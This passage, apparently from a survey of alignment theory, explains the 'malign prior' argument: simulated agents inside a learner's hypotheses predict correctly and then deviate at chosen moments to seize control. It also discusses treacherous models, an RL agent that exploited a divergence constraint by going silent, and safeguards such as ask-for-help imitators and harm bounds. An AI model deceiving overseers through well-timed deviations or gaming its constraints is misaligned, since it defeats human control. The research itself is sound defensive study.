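Kosoy makes a similar point in her review of Xu's post, with a story about wizards who summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, but it can't see why it should be this being and not a wizard or a milkmaid. The best explanation it finds is that a civilisation in some simpler universe is simulating precisely its point of view, so it sets out to please the simulators. Kosoy argues that such reasoning requires a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses about the agent's own observations, and enough intelligence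 to work out what other civilisations would do. None of these is specific to Solomonoff's formula. She calls an agent "cartesian" if its hypotheses are about its own observations. Each hypothesis needs a bridge rule, which specifies how events in a world become the agent's observations, and the adversarial hypotheses win because their bridge rules are shorter.

Even so, Wyeth guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice, because Adversaria would have to meet demanding conditions. It must be computationally simple, and intelligent life must evolve there by itself. If the program described intelligence directly, it would be simpler to use that description to point to the predictor in the real Predictoria. Life must probably also evolve early, since a pointer to a late time may be long. Xu notes that some enormous numbers have short descriptions, but Wyeth thinks that simple ways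 around this problem conflict with the requirement that life evolve by itself.

The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other possible worlds, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and must have a lot of computing power to spare. They may have to coordinate with simulators in other worlds, although no computable world contains a device that evaluates the universal prior. Predictoria must be computable too, and preferably simple, and its learner must be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth says that even if all these conditions hold, the adversarial hypothesis has no drastic advantage at the start and loses weight over time. He still finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument.

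### Whether the agents could carry out the plan

Xu considers the objection that a predictor which is correct for a long time and then deviates must be more complicated than one that stays correct. This is true of the rule "the intended concept, except at input one million", whose program has to contain the exception. But the program of an adversarial hypothesis generates a world whose agents decide when to deviate, so it doesn't contain the exceptions, just as a chess program can play a move that appears nowhere in its code. The objection is still partly right, because not all agents would choose this strategy. If one civilisation in a thousand would, the hypothesis loses about 10 bits. That penalty is small, but several like it could add up to more than the hypothesis's advantage.

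Other critics expect the agents' influences to cancel, since civilisations with different values would push each decision in different directions. If the agents expect this too, they may not try. Xu replies that a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so the simplest world containing such agents may dominate. If its program is 20 bits shorter than the next shortest, it has about a million times the weight. Different civilisations may also care about different decisions. Even if a hundred of them had equal weight and wanted different things, each could act with a probability of 1 percent and get its way about one time in a hundred. Xu mentions that they might also bargain without communicating, by predicting what the others would agree to, but this is even more speculative than the rest.

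Xu also discusses whether the agents could control a useful output, since most of our universe is permanently beyond human reach and the simplest rule for reading a cell starts at time zero, long before any life exists. Christiano answers that the honest hypothesis has the same problem, because its program also needs a complicated rule to read a particular camera from a particular date. The agents' rule has to be simple only relative to the rules of other programs that predict equally well. Some rules might read a cell too often for any machine to keep up, but the agents could calculate all their predictions beforehand and broadcast them later. If physics prevents this, they would use the simplest rule they can satisfy.

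The agents never find out whether they guessed the output rule, though. If they guess wrong, their program's output doesn't match the learner's data, and the learner rules the program out. Christiano still expects them to do better than a camera, because nobody builds a camera to suit an output rule. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the relative frequency of two sets of programs, and nobody has counted the programs in either set.

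The plan would also take a lot of computing power, because the agents would have to predict how people in other universes use the prior. They could instead use that computing power for things they value at home. Xu answers that the computation needed is roughly fixed while the number of universes they could influence is large, and that some civilisations will have far more computing power than others. The plan could still take too much computation if the decision depends on precise historical details. A designer could therefore defend against it by making the choice of reference machine depend on such details. The agents would then have to simulate history very precisely to know which prior they were trying to influence. Xu points out that this defence fails if some civilisations find precise simulation easy, or if civilisations that each suit a different machine can coordinate.

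### Whether the beliefs might simply be correct

Wyeth's original objection deserves an answer, because a learner that really is in a simulation would be right to think so. Kosoy gives an example that most people would accept. If the only explanation for the exact value of a physical constant were that simulators prefer it, that would be evidence for the simulation hypothesis, and an intelligent system would be right to use it.

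In the usual version of the argument, however, the learner concludes that it is in a simulation because of who it is, so the conclusion depends on its point of view. Kosoy notes that simulators have a reason to deceive a powerful adviser and little reason to deceive a milkmaid. An AI and its user could therefore have the same evidence about the world and still disagree about whether it is real.

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument depends little on Solomonoff's method and that a more general argument can replace that part. A general version needs no description lengths. If a reasoner believes that most observers with its evidence are in simulations, it should believe that it is probably in one too, which gives it a reason to do what the simulators reward. This makes the argument relevant to many more systems.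 But it also makes the conclusion easier to reject, because it rests on disputed premises about how to count observers, which no theorem about universal priors supports.

One commenter on Wyeth's post objects that we can't infer what the simulators want from the simulation hypothesis, since it is compatible with any values. Wyeth replies that if only one simulating civilisation exists, the universal mixture will predict its values, although they may be hard to work out in practice. If there are several, their values may have enough in common to steer the predictions in the same direction.

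### Whether a different decision theory would help

Another commenter suggests that the problem is how the learner acts on its beliefs. The simulators run their simulations only because they expect to gain influence. If a learner would never do what they want, they have no reason to simulate it, so it is less likely to be in such a simulation. The learner could therefore protect itself by adopting a policy of ignoring them.

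The reply is that a policy can't replace beliefs, because an agent needs a model of its situation to decide what to do, and it gets that model from its prior. It can't tell which of its beliefs come from adversarial hypotheses, because to the agent they are all beliefs about the world. If its model predicts that every action but one leads to disaster, it will choose the remaining action under almost any decision theory.

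The defender of this approach wants the model to include the agent's policy, so that the probability of being simulated depends on how the agent would respond. But that requires a theory of what would be true if the agent's reasoning had reached a different conclusion. The commenters agree that nobody has formalised such a theory, so the proposal is still a research direction and cannot yet serve as a defence.

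Something simpler may be enough for an agent with fixed values. A commenter on Xu's post argues that adversarial hypotheses may dominate an agent's predictions of its experiences without dominating what it values. If the agent cares about what happens to people, and its choices affect billions of people in the real world but hardly any in a simulation, it should act as though it were in the real world even if it thinks this unlikely. But this protects only an agent that already knows what it values. A system that learns its goals from labels or human behaviour must first interpret those data, and an adversarial hypothesis can corrupt the interpretation.

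Xu adds that the problem might disappear by symmetry. If every civilisation recognises that universal priors are dangerous and avoids them, there is nobody to influence and so no reason to try. But this fails if even one civilisation has enormous computing power and hasn't thought of the argument.

### Whether enough data would remove the agents

A second reviewer of Xu's post finds the argument suspicious because it seems to contradict the regret bound. In any computable world, the mixture eventually predicts as well as the best program. Agents who keep making deliberate errors lose all their weight, so with enough training data they should be unable to influence the predictions. The reviewer grants that the bound fails in worlds that contain the learner or react to it, but those worlds are a problem even without adversarial hypotheses. He expects a theory that handles such worlds properly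 to remove the adversarial hypotheses as well.

The first reply to this review points out that some decisions are never followed by feedback. If the agents can recognise such decisions, they can predict perfectly everywhere else and deviate only on those. Their program then never loses any weight, so more data don't help. The tank learner had the same problem, though it was wrong by accident. The same reply expresses doubt that a better treatment of embedded learners would help, since a learner with a reflective oracle seems to face the same problem.

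Even if feedback does follow, the regret bound allows a few well-timed errors. Suppose an adversarial hypothesis starts 40 bits ahead of the honest one, and both have predicted equally well so far. On a critical prediction, the adversarial hypothesis gives the true outcome a probability of about one in a thousand, while the honest hypothesis gives it a probability close to one. The mixture follows the adversarial hypothesis and makes a serious error, which reduces that hypothesis's lead by 10 bits, to 30. Its agents can do this four times before the two hypotheses have equal weight. The mixture's total loss is then about 40 bits, well within the 1,000 bits that the regret bound allows for an honest hypothesis of that length.

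Whether that matters depends on the stakes. Four bad forecasts would do a weather forecaster little harm, but four errors at moments the agents chose might be enough for them to take control of a system that people can't switch off again. The reviewer replied that designers need to be able to tell which answer was right on every kind of question the agents could recognise. Designers could then train the system on examples of each kind before relying on it. People can't supply those answers for many of the questions in the previous section, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

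### Priors that leave simulations out

A designer might prefer to exclude simulation hypotheses from the class altogether, but they are hard to define. Programs that contain simulations aren't labeled as such, and no algorithm can determine what an arbitrary program will do. A filter that is too narrow lets adversarial hypotheses through, while one that is too broad removes non-adversarial hypotheses about worlds where people run computer models. In either case, the class no longer contains every computable hypothesis, so the designer gives up part of the guarantee that made a universal prior attractive.

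Kosoy instead proposes removing the advantage that simulations have. In her theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the infra-Bayesian work on incomplete models, hypotheses describe the universe itself, without a bridge rule connecting it to one agent's observations. An adversarial hypothesis can no longer gain an advantage by explaining why the data come from this particular observer. She asks what else it could explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis doesn't. She also suspects that an AI and its user would converge to the same beliefs if both reasoned this way, but has not proved it.

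Kosoy claims only that this would make the advantage of adversarial hypotheses less than astronomical, not that it would eliminate them. A sceptic in the same discussion replies that the advantage would have to become quite small. Suppose a system acts alone only if its leading hypothesis has more than 99.9999999 percent of the weight. That threshold protects the user only if the honest hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the adversarial one, and the sceptic doubts that removing bridge rules is enough to ensure this.

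### Whether computable learners inherit the problem

Nobody can run the universal mixture, so the argument matters in practice only if it also applies to learners that people can build. In the title of a post, Charlie Steiner accepted that the universal prior is malign but added "It's not a big deal." Xu also allows that the problem may not matter in the real world, since the prior is so hard to compute. Kosoy disagrees and thinks any sufficiently powerful cartesian agent that prefers simple explanations is vulnerable to the problem.

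*Malign Prior Arguments* (2026), a list of posts on the topic edited by Demski, includes a 2024 question by the blogger nostalgebraist about the computing power that the inner agents would need. The agents live in a computable world, so they can't evaluate the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. At best they can reason about learners that use a computable substitute. But people choose a substitute because it is practical, and a practical method gives little weight to programs that must simulate a whole universe before they print anything. So the agents can influence the universal prior, but they have almost no influence on the practical substitutes, which are the only methods whose use they can study.

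The agents also face a problem of self-reference if they simulate the learner to see how it will use their output. The simulated learner runs the program for the agents' world, which contains the agents and their simulation, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above because it also has to compute everything else in its universe. The simulation therefore never catches up with the agents' present, so they can't read their next action from it.

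The best reply is that the agents don't need an exact simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which kinds of advice will impress it and exploit the other nine's weaknesses without simulating the government. A chess program can also play well if it assumes that its opponent's moves far ahead will be random. Similarly, agents could reason about what learners in other worlds typically do. Nostalgebraist answered that a small error at one level might not stay small, because each approximate learner contains agents who use a still rougher approximation. The participants agreed that settling this would require a formal model, which they don't have.

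The reply also depends on a gap in efficiency between the learner and the hypotheses it considers. A learner that tries all 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, running each for up to 10¹² steps per prediction, uses up to 10⁴² steps, while each hypothesis gets only 10¹². A hypothesis that reasons intelligently could still beat most of the others, because trying every program is a very inefficient way to predict. If the outer search made the best use of its computing power, no inner program could do better with a fraction of it. Real learning methods aren't optimal, so an inner program could still do better, but this becomes less likely as the outer method improves.

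In the discussion below Xu's post, the sceptic of Kosoy's proposal says that if a learner finds and runs a hypothesis much more intelligent than itself, its designer is using computing power badly and should avoid that situation for other reasons too. He thinks adversarial hypotheses are unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. Kosoy objects that the learner only has to reason about what the simulators would do, without running their world, and that this need not be wasteful.

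### What limits on length and time would exclude

A strict limit on running time removes the hypotheses in Xu's original argument, because evolving intelligent life from simple physics would take far more steps than any practical limit allows. For this reason, one commenter on Wyeth's post prefers to think about learners with such limits, and notes that these learners keep the regret bound relative to programs within the limits.

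Others reply that the same cut-off excludes our own universe, and with it the correct hypothesis that was supposed to compete with the adversarial one. The learner then keeps whatever fast program predicts best, which might be a general learning algorithm with its own prior. If that algorithm also has goals, it can predict accurately until an error would serve those goals. The commenter who defends cut-offs doubts that such an algorithm would be the shortest program, since it would have to contain another program that does the predicting. His critic answers that a moderately complicated world can easily take more bits to describe than many learning algorithms do.

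The simple speed prior divides each program's weight by its number of steps. A world that needs 10⁶⁰ steps to produce its predictions therefore loses about 199 bits, while a rival that needs a trillion steps loses about 40. This 159-bit difference is much larger than the 30 to 40 bits that Xu's agents gain by choosing their targets. But these step counts are invented, and the faster rival might need a longer program, so the example shows only that the penalty could be decisive. Xu agrees that a speed prior might help, but warns that a world with very fast agents could still dominate.

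He also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that a program that is fast overall may still waste steps. A quick way to classify pictures may be to search for a neural network and then use it. Searching for a fast network could take more time than the faster network would save. The fastest program overall may therefore use a network that does some unnecessary computation, and that computation could serve a goal of the network's own. In this case the agent would come from the search inside the program, so it wouldn't have to evolve in a universe.

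### What this implies for trained networks

According to Xu, Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks and concludes that the implicit prior in their training may also generalise catastrophically. This claim needs its own evidence, because training starts with one set of parameters and gradually adjusts them to reduce the error on the training data, rather than assigning weights to a list of programs. Mingard and colleagues measured a simplicity bias in random networks, but that isn't evidence about programs that contain agents.

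The direct evidence for adversarial hypotheses is weak even in the ideal case. Xu and Wyeth rely on reasoning about description lengths that nobody can calculate, and neither cites an observation of such a hypothesis in any learner. One commenter on Wyeth's post expects advanced AI systems to reason with rules of thumb, as people do, and to dismiss messages from hypothetical simulators for the same reasons people do. Someone who replied to Kosoy's review of Xu's post found it hard to imagine being more than 95 percent sure of any argument about simulations. Kosoy answered that people don't yet know what a complete theory of other civilisations would imply, and that a more intelligent system might find it convincing.

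A trained system could also acquire goals its designers don't want because those goals did well in training, without any reference to other universes. Evidence of this would be a good reason to worry about the system, but it would not show that agents in simulated worlds had influenced it, because the causes are different. The remedies differ too, since a designer could reduce the risk from training by changing the training data or the feedback, whereas Christiano's argument would apply to an ideal universal mixture even if every label it received were correct.

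## Asking for help when the leading hypotheses disagree

A learner with a universal class can't wait for all its hypotheses to agree, because some program always disagrees with the rest. It also can't safely follow its single best hypothesis, which may be a labeller model or contain agents with aims of their own. The main compromise proposed is to keep only the hypotheses with substantial weight, act to the extent that they agree, and otherwise ask a person. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a learner of this kind and proved several guarantees for it.

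Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's learner imitates a person, the demonstrator. It tries to choose each action with the same probability as she would, and its hypotheses are models of how she chooses. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. This learner gets no restarts and no separate training phase, so a mistake at any step can be permanent.

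### How the imitator chooses

At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight.
2. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives to the action, and takes the action with that probability.
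4. If the kept models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead.

The weights change only when the demonstrator acts, because the imitator's own choices are not evidence about her.

Suppose an importer's machine must ship or discard each papaya as an inspector would. It has three models of her, which give these probabilities for a papaya with a faint grey spot:

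| Model | Weight | Ship | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

With α = 0.05, the machine keeps B because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99. It drops C because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The lowest probabilities that A and B give are 0.6 for shipping and 0.1 for discarding, so the machine asks with a probability of 0.3. Other thresholds give very different behaviour:

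| α | Models kept | Ship | Discard | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | A and B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.005 | A, B and C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose the inspector knows that the spot is mould, so C is true. With α = 0.05, the machine probably ships the first mouldy papaya. But once it asks and she discards one, the weights become 0.66, 0.26 and 0.07. C is now above the threshold, and the machine stops shipping such fruit. With α = 0.2, it keeps only A, so it never asks, its weights never change, and it ships nine of every ten mouldy papayas forever.

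The lowest threshold prevents this, but it wastes the inspector's time if A is true. She has to deal with nine out of ten spotted papayas until she ships one, which rules out C.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that the class is finite or countable and contains the demonstrator's true policy with some positive weight w. They need no assumption about the environment, which the imitator doesn't have to predict.

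The imitator's safety depends on keeping the true model. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of ever dropping it is at most α/w. If C is true in the papaya example, w is 0.01, so α must be at most 0.0001 to guarantee that this risk is no more than 1 percent.

The proof starts from the fact that the weights add up to one, so the imitator always keeps any model whose weight is at least α. Bad luck can lower the true model's weight, but one divided by that weight never rises on average. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this inverse to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the stock had more than a 1 percent chance of ever rising a hundredfold, an investor could profit on average by buying it and waiting for the rise. So the true model's weight has at most a 1 percent chance of ever falling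 below a hundredth of its starting value.

As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator would be to take that action. If she would never take an action, the imitator therefore has zero probability of taking it by itself.

A second theorem limits how often the imitator asks. If θₜ is the probability that it asks at step t, and |A| is the number of available actions, then

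expected sum of θₜ³ ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. If θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop asking.

Two more theorems compare the imitator with the demonstrator. The first shows that while the imitator keeps the true model, its action probabilities converge to hers. The second shows that an event that would have been very unlikely with her in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. However, the second theorem gives only a weak upper bound on the event's probability under the imitator. Even for extremely rare events, squaring the probability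 under the demonstrator lowers the bound only by a factor of about eight, and the bound grows with the length of time considered.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the method on an invented travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three picky clients, and the imitator has about half a million models of her. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The method can do far better than its guarantee, at least when the class is small and contains the truth.

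### What a safe threshold means in a universal class

In a universal class, a true model that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. To keep the risk of dropping it near 0.1 percent, α must be about 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰. The limit on the sum of cubes then has more than 1,200 digits, whereas the universal mixture's regret in the same situation is at most 1,000 bits.

A better proof might lower this limit, but much of the problem would remain. The rule "the intended concept, except at input one million" has a program only a little longer than the concept's. So even when the concept has most of the weight, a threshold of 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰ still keeps this rule, along with similar rules for practically every other input the imitator will meet. The imitator then asks about every new input, like a learner that waits for all its hypotheses to agree.

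The imitator could first watch the demonstrator for a long time and treat the resulting posterior as its new prior. If the true model then has half the weight, a threshold of one in 2,000 is safe enough. Rules with untested exceptions have weights far below that threshold, so the imitator can act by itself.

But one of those exceptions might be real, in which case the true model has a tiny weight even after the long period of watching, and the imitator drops it. The designers therefore need to know the true model's weight roughly, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they can't offer general guidance on estimating it.

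### The debate over the true model's weight

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) presented the imitator as a way to limit what a learned program with goals of its own could achieve. To change a prediction, such a program has to disagree with the true model, and the imitator then asks for help.

Paul Christiano replied with a case in which the learner has to ask an enormous number of questions. Suppose there are N models, only one of them true, and N decisions. On one decision, all the false models agree on the same catastrophic action, and only the true model differs. On each of the others, a different false model alone disagrees with the rest. The learner can't tell whether the model that disagrees is the true one, so it has to ask every time.

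With equal weights, the number of questions is therefore one divided by the true model's weight. The universal mixture would make only one mistake in this case, but it would be the catastrophic one. Christiano thought the true model's weight was probably less than 2^(−10¹⁴), which corresponds to a description length of a hundred trillion bits.

Cohen accepted the example but thought it unrealistic for most of the learning process. One paragraph of text would eliminate at least half of the models that start ahead of the true one, because they would have predicted different text. At this rate, the true model's weight grows exponentially. Progress may slow once the remaining false models all predict well and err on purpose at different moments. Cohen argued that the number of questions then depends on how much weight these treacherous models have compared with the true one.

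Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm for deciding when to ask a person for help, assuming the person always gives the same answer in the same situation. Suppose we know that the treacherous models have a total weight of at most ε, and that the true model has a weight of at least δ. The learner discards every model with a weight below δ. It answers by itself if the remaining models all agree, or if one answer leads the other by more than ε, since the treacherous models can't have caused such a lead. Otherwise it asks the person.

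Each question at first removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each removes at least one model with a weight of δ or more. The total is therefore roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, this is about a thousand questions.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions in Kosoy's simplified case, but doubted that ε/δ is small. He argued that among programs a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the intended model needed a hundred bits more than an effective treacherous one, which would make ε/δ about 10³⁰.

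Cohen guessed that the intended model would be shorter, because a treacherous model has to work out the truth and then decide when to deviate from it. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts. The universe simulations behind the malign-prior argument, for example, might describe a person more briefly than a direct model of her does. Kosoy suggested changing the prior so that simulated worlds lose this advantage, but Christiano feared that any remaining flaw in the prior could be exploited.

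None of the participants in the discussion could estimate ε or δ from data. They also left open whether practical learning methods could use such an algorithm. Christiano expected efficient methods to run one hypothesis most of the time. If so, running enough hypotheses to compare them could multiply the computation required by ε/δ as well. They also disagreed about whether any amount of training can reveal a hypothesis that will behave differently later.

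All these arguments assume realizability again. Cohen argues that an imitator avoids the problem of a learner too small to contain its world, because it only has to model a person and can be larger than that person. This is an advantage over predicting the whole environment. But a computable imitator can't use the full universal class, so Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest using programs whose running time grows at most linearly with input length. They concede that a computational model will never match a real demonstrator exactly. They think it plausible that a close approximation would be safe enough, but have not proved it.

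### Using an imitator to restrain an optimiser

An imitator can also constrain a more capable system. Developers often train a language model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs. To keep it from exploiting flaws in the reward, they penalise it for moving too far from a base model that imitates human text. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's probabilities and the base model's, averaged over the trained model's outputs.

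In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that this constraint may fail if the base model is a universal Bayesian imitator. Suppose a person never takes a certain action but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that takes the action at that rate has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

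Their main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred. For every model of the person, the universal class contains a second model that behaves identically until some new event happens, and then follows a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. The second model's program is only Δ bits longer, where Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward, the search for a good policy and one technical quantity.

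Before the event, the two models have made the same predictions, so the second still has at least 2^(−Δ) of the first one's weight. After the event, the agent can therefore adopt the high-reward policy with a total divergence of about Δ bits. If Δ is 200, that is 0.0002 bits per action over a million actions. The policy is consistent with the person's record, even though she might never behave this way.

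More data about the person hardly helps. Events in the data no longer count as new, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Designers need the constraint when they have specified the reward badly, which is also the only case in which high reward is dangerous.

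They also trained a language model to see whether something similar happens in practice. An agent built on Mixtral, an open base model, played a teacher and got a higher reward when an automatic rating scored its student's replies as more positive. Its divergence from the base model over a whole conversation was limited to 10 or 20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With 10 nats, an agent can do with certainty something that the base model does about once in 22,000 conversations.

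With the larger budget, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, a safe score, and once the conversation had become silent, the base model predicted more silence. The agent therefore used most of its budget in the first few turns and needed little more to stay silent. With the smaller budget, it did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's conversations over those of the agent with the larger budget 89 percent of the time.

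This supports the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show. It doesn't test the whole theorem, which relies on near-optimal policies being simple because a short program can search for them. Silence is simple in itself, and Mixtral is a trained network rather than a universal mixture.

The proposed remedy is to measure the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. As long as that imitator keeps the true model among its leading hypotheses, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent that stays within a given divergence from the imitator therefore stays within the same divergence from the person, and it cannot do anything she would never do.

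Sometimes no policy meets this constraint, and the agent has to ask for help. The remedy also still needs a threshold below the true model's weight. In 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues knew of no practical way to approximate the cautious imitator. They thought a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but were reluctant to recommend it where errors could be catastrophic unless there was a strong argument that the group covered all the plausible hypotheses.

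### Bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use the same idea to check actions that another system proposes. Each of their hypotheses is a theory of the world that gives a probability that an action will cause harm. They imagine a committee of experts whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee uses its most pessimistic member's estimate, it can't underestimate the danger.

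In the easier case, observations are independent and come from one unchanging source. For each theory, we multiply its posterior weight by the probability it assigns to harm, and choose the theory with the highest product. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability under that theory. This holds for any positive prior weight on the true theory, but the result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

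If the observations depend on one another, the true theory's starting weight w enters the bound directly. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every step,

true probability of harm ≤ highest product / (δ × w)

Suppose w is 0.001 and δ is 0.01. If some theory has a posterior weight of 1 percent and assigns harm a probability of 1 percent, the bound is at least 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

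A stronger version uses the imitator's threshold rule, with α below δ × w, to decide which theories to keep, then takes the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. With a universal prior, this α is again so small that the kept theories include some in which a harmless action is disastrous just this once, so the check would reject almost everything. Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it.

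They tested the check on a small gambling task with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward rules, in which a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. With a very low α, the check blocked nearly all actions, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With a high α, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between did slightly better or slightly worse than the ordinary Bayesian average of the theories' harm probabilities, so the check showed no clear advantage even though the class of theories was small and contained the truth.

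Small risks also accumulate over repeated actions. If the check allows a 10 percent risk each time, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions can reach 93 percent, even if the check uses the true probabilities.

The threshold helps with one problem from the discussion of labeller models, where one theory might predict when harm occurs and another when someone records it. As long as the records are correct, a low enough α keeps both theories. If tampering with the records counts as harmful under the theory about actual harm, the check can block the first attempt to tamper. But wrong records would count against that theory, just as the taster's mistakes counted against the intended concept.

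### Asking for help without a universal prior

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) avoids the question of the true hypothesis's weight by relying on similarity between situations. Any untried action might lead to permanent success or permanent disaster, so no learner can guarantee good results without outside information. The paper's agent gets this information from a mentor, whom it asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has seen. Otherwise, it applies what it learned from similar situations.

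Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. This holds even if some mistakes are permanent and the agent never meets the same situation twice. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator has no such guarantee about reward. According to Plaut and colleagues, earlier methods that guaranteed reward under permanent mistakes, including one Kosoy published in 2019, worked only for a finite number of situations.

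Designers then have to supply a good measure of similarity and a known class of policies. The measure must also be fairly simple. If it compares situations by n features, the upper bound on the average shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Reducing this bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps with one feature, and 10²² times as many with ten.
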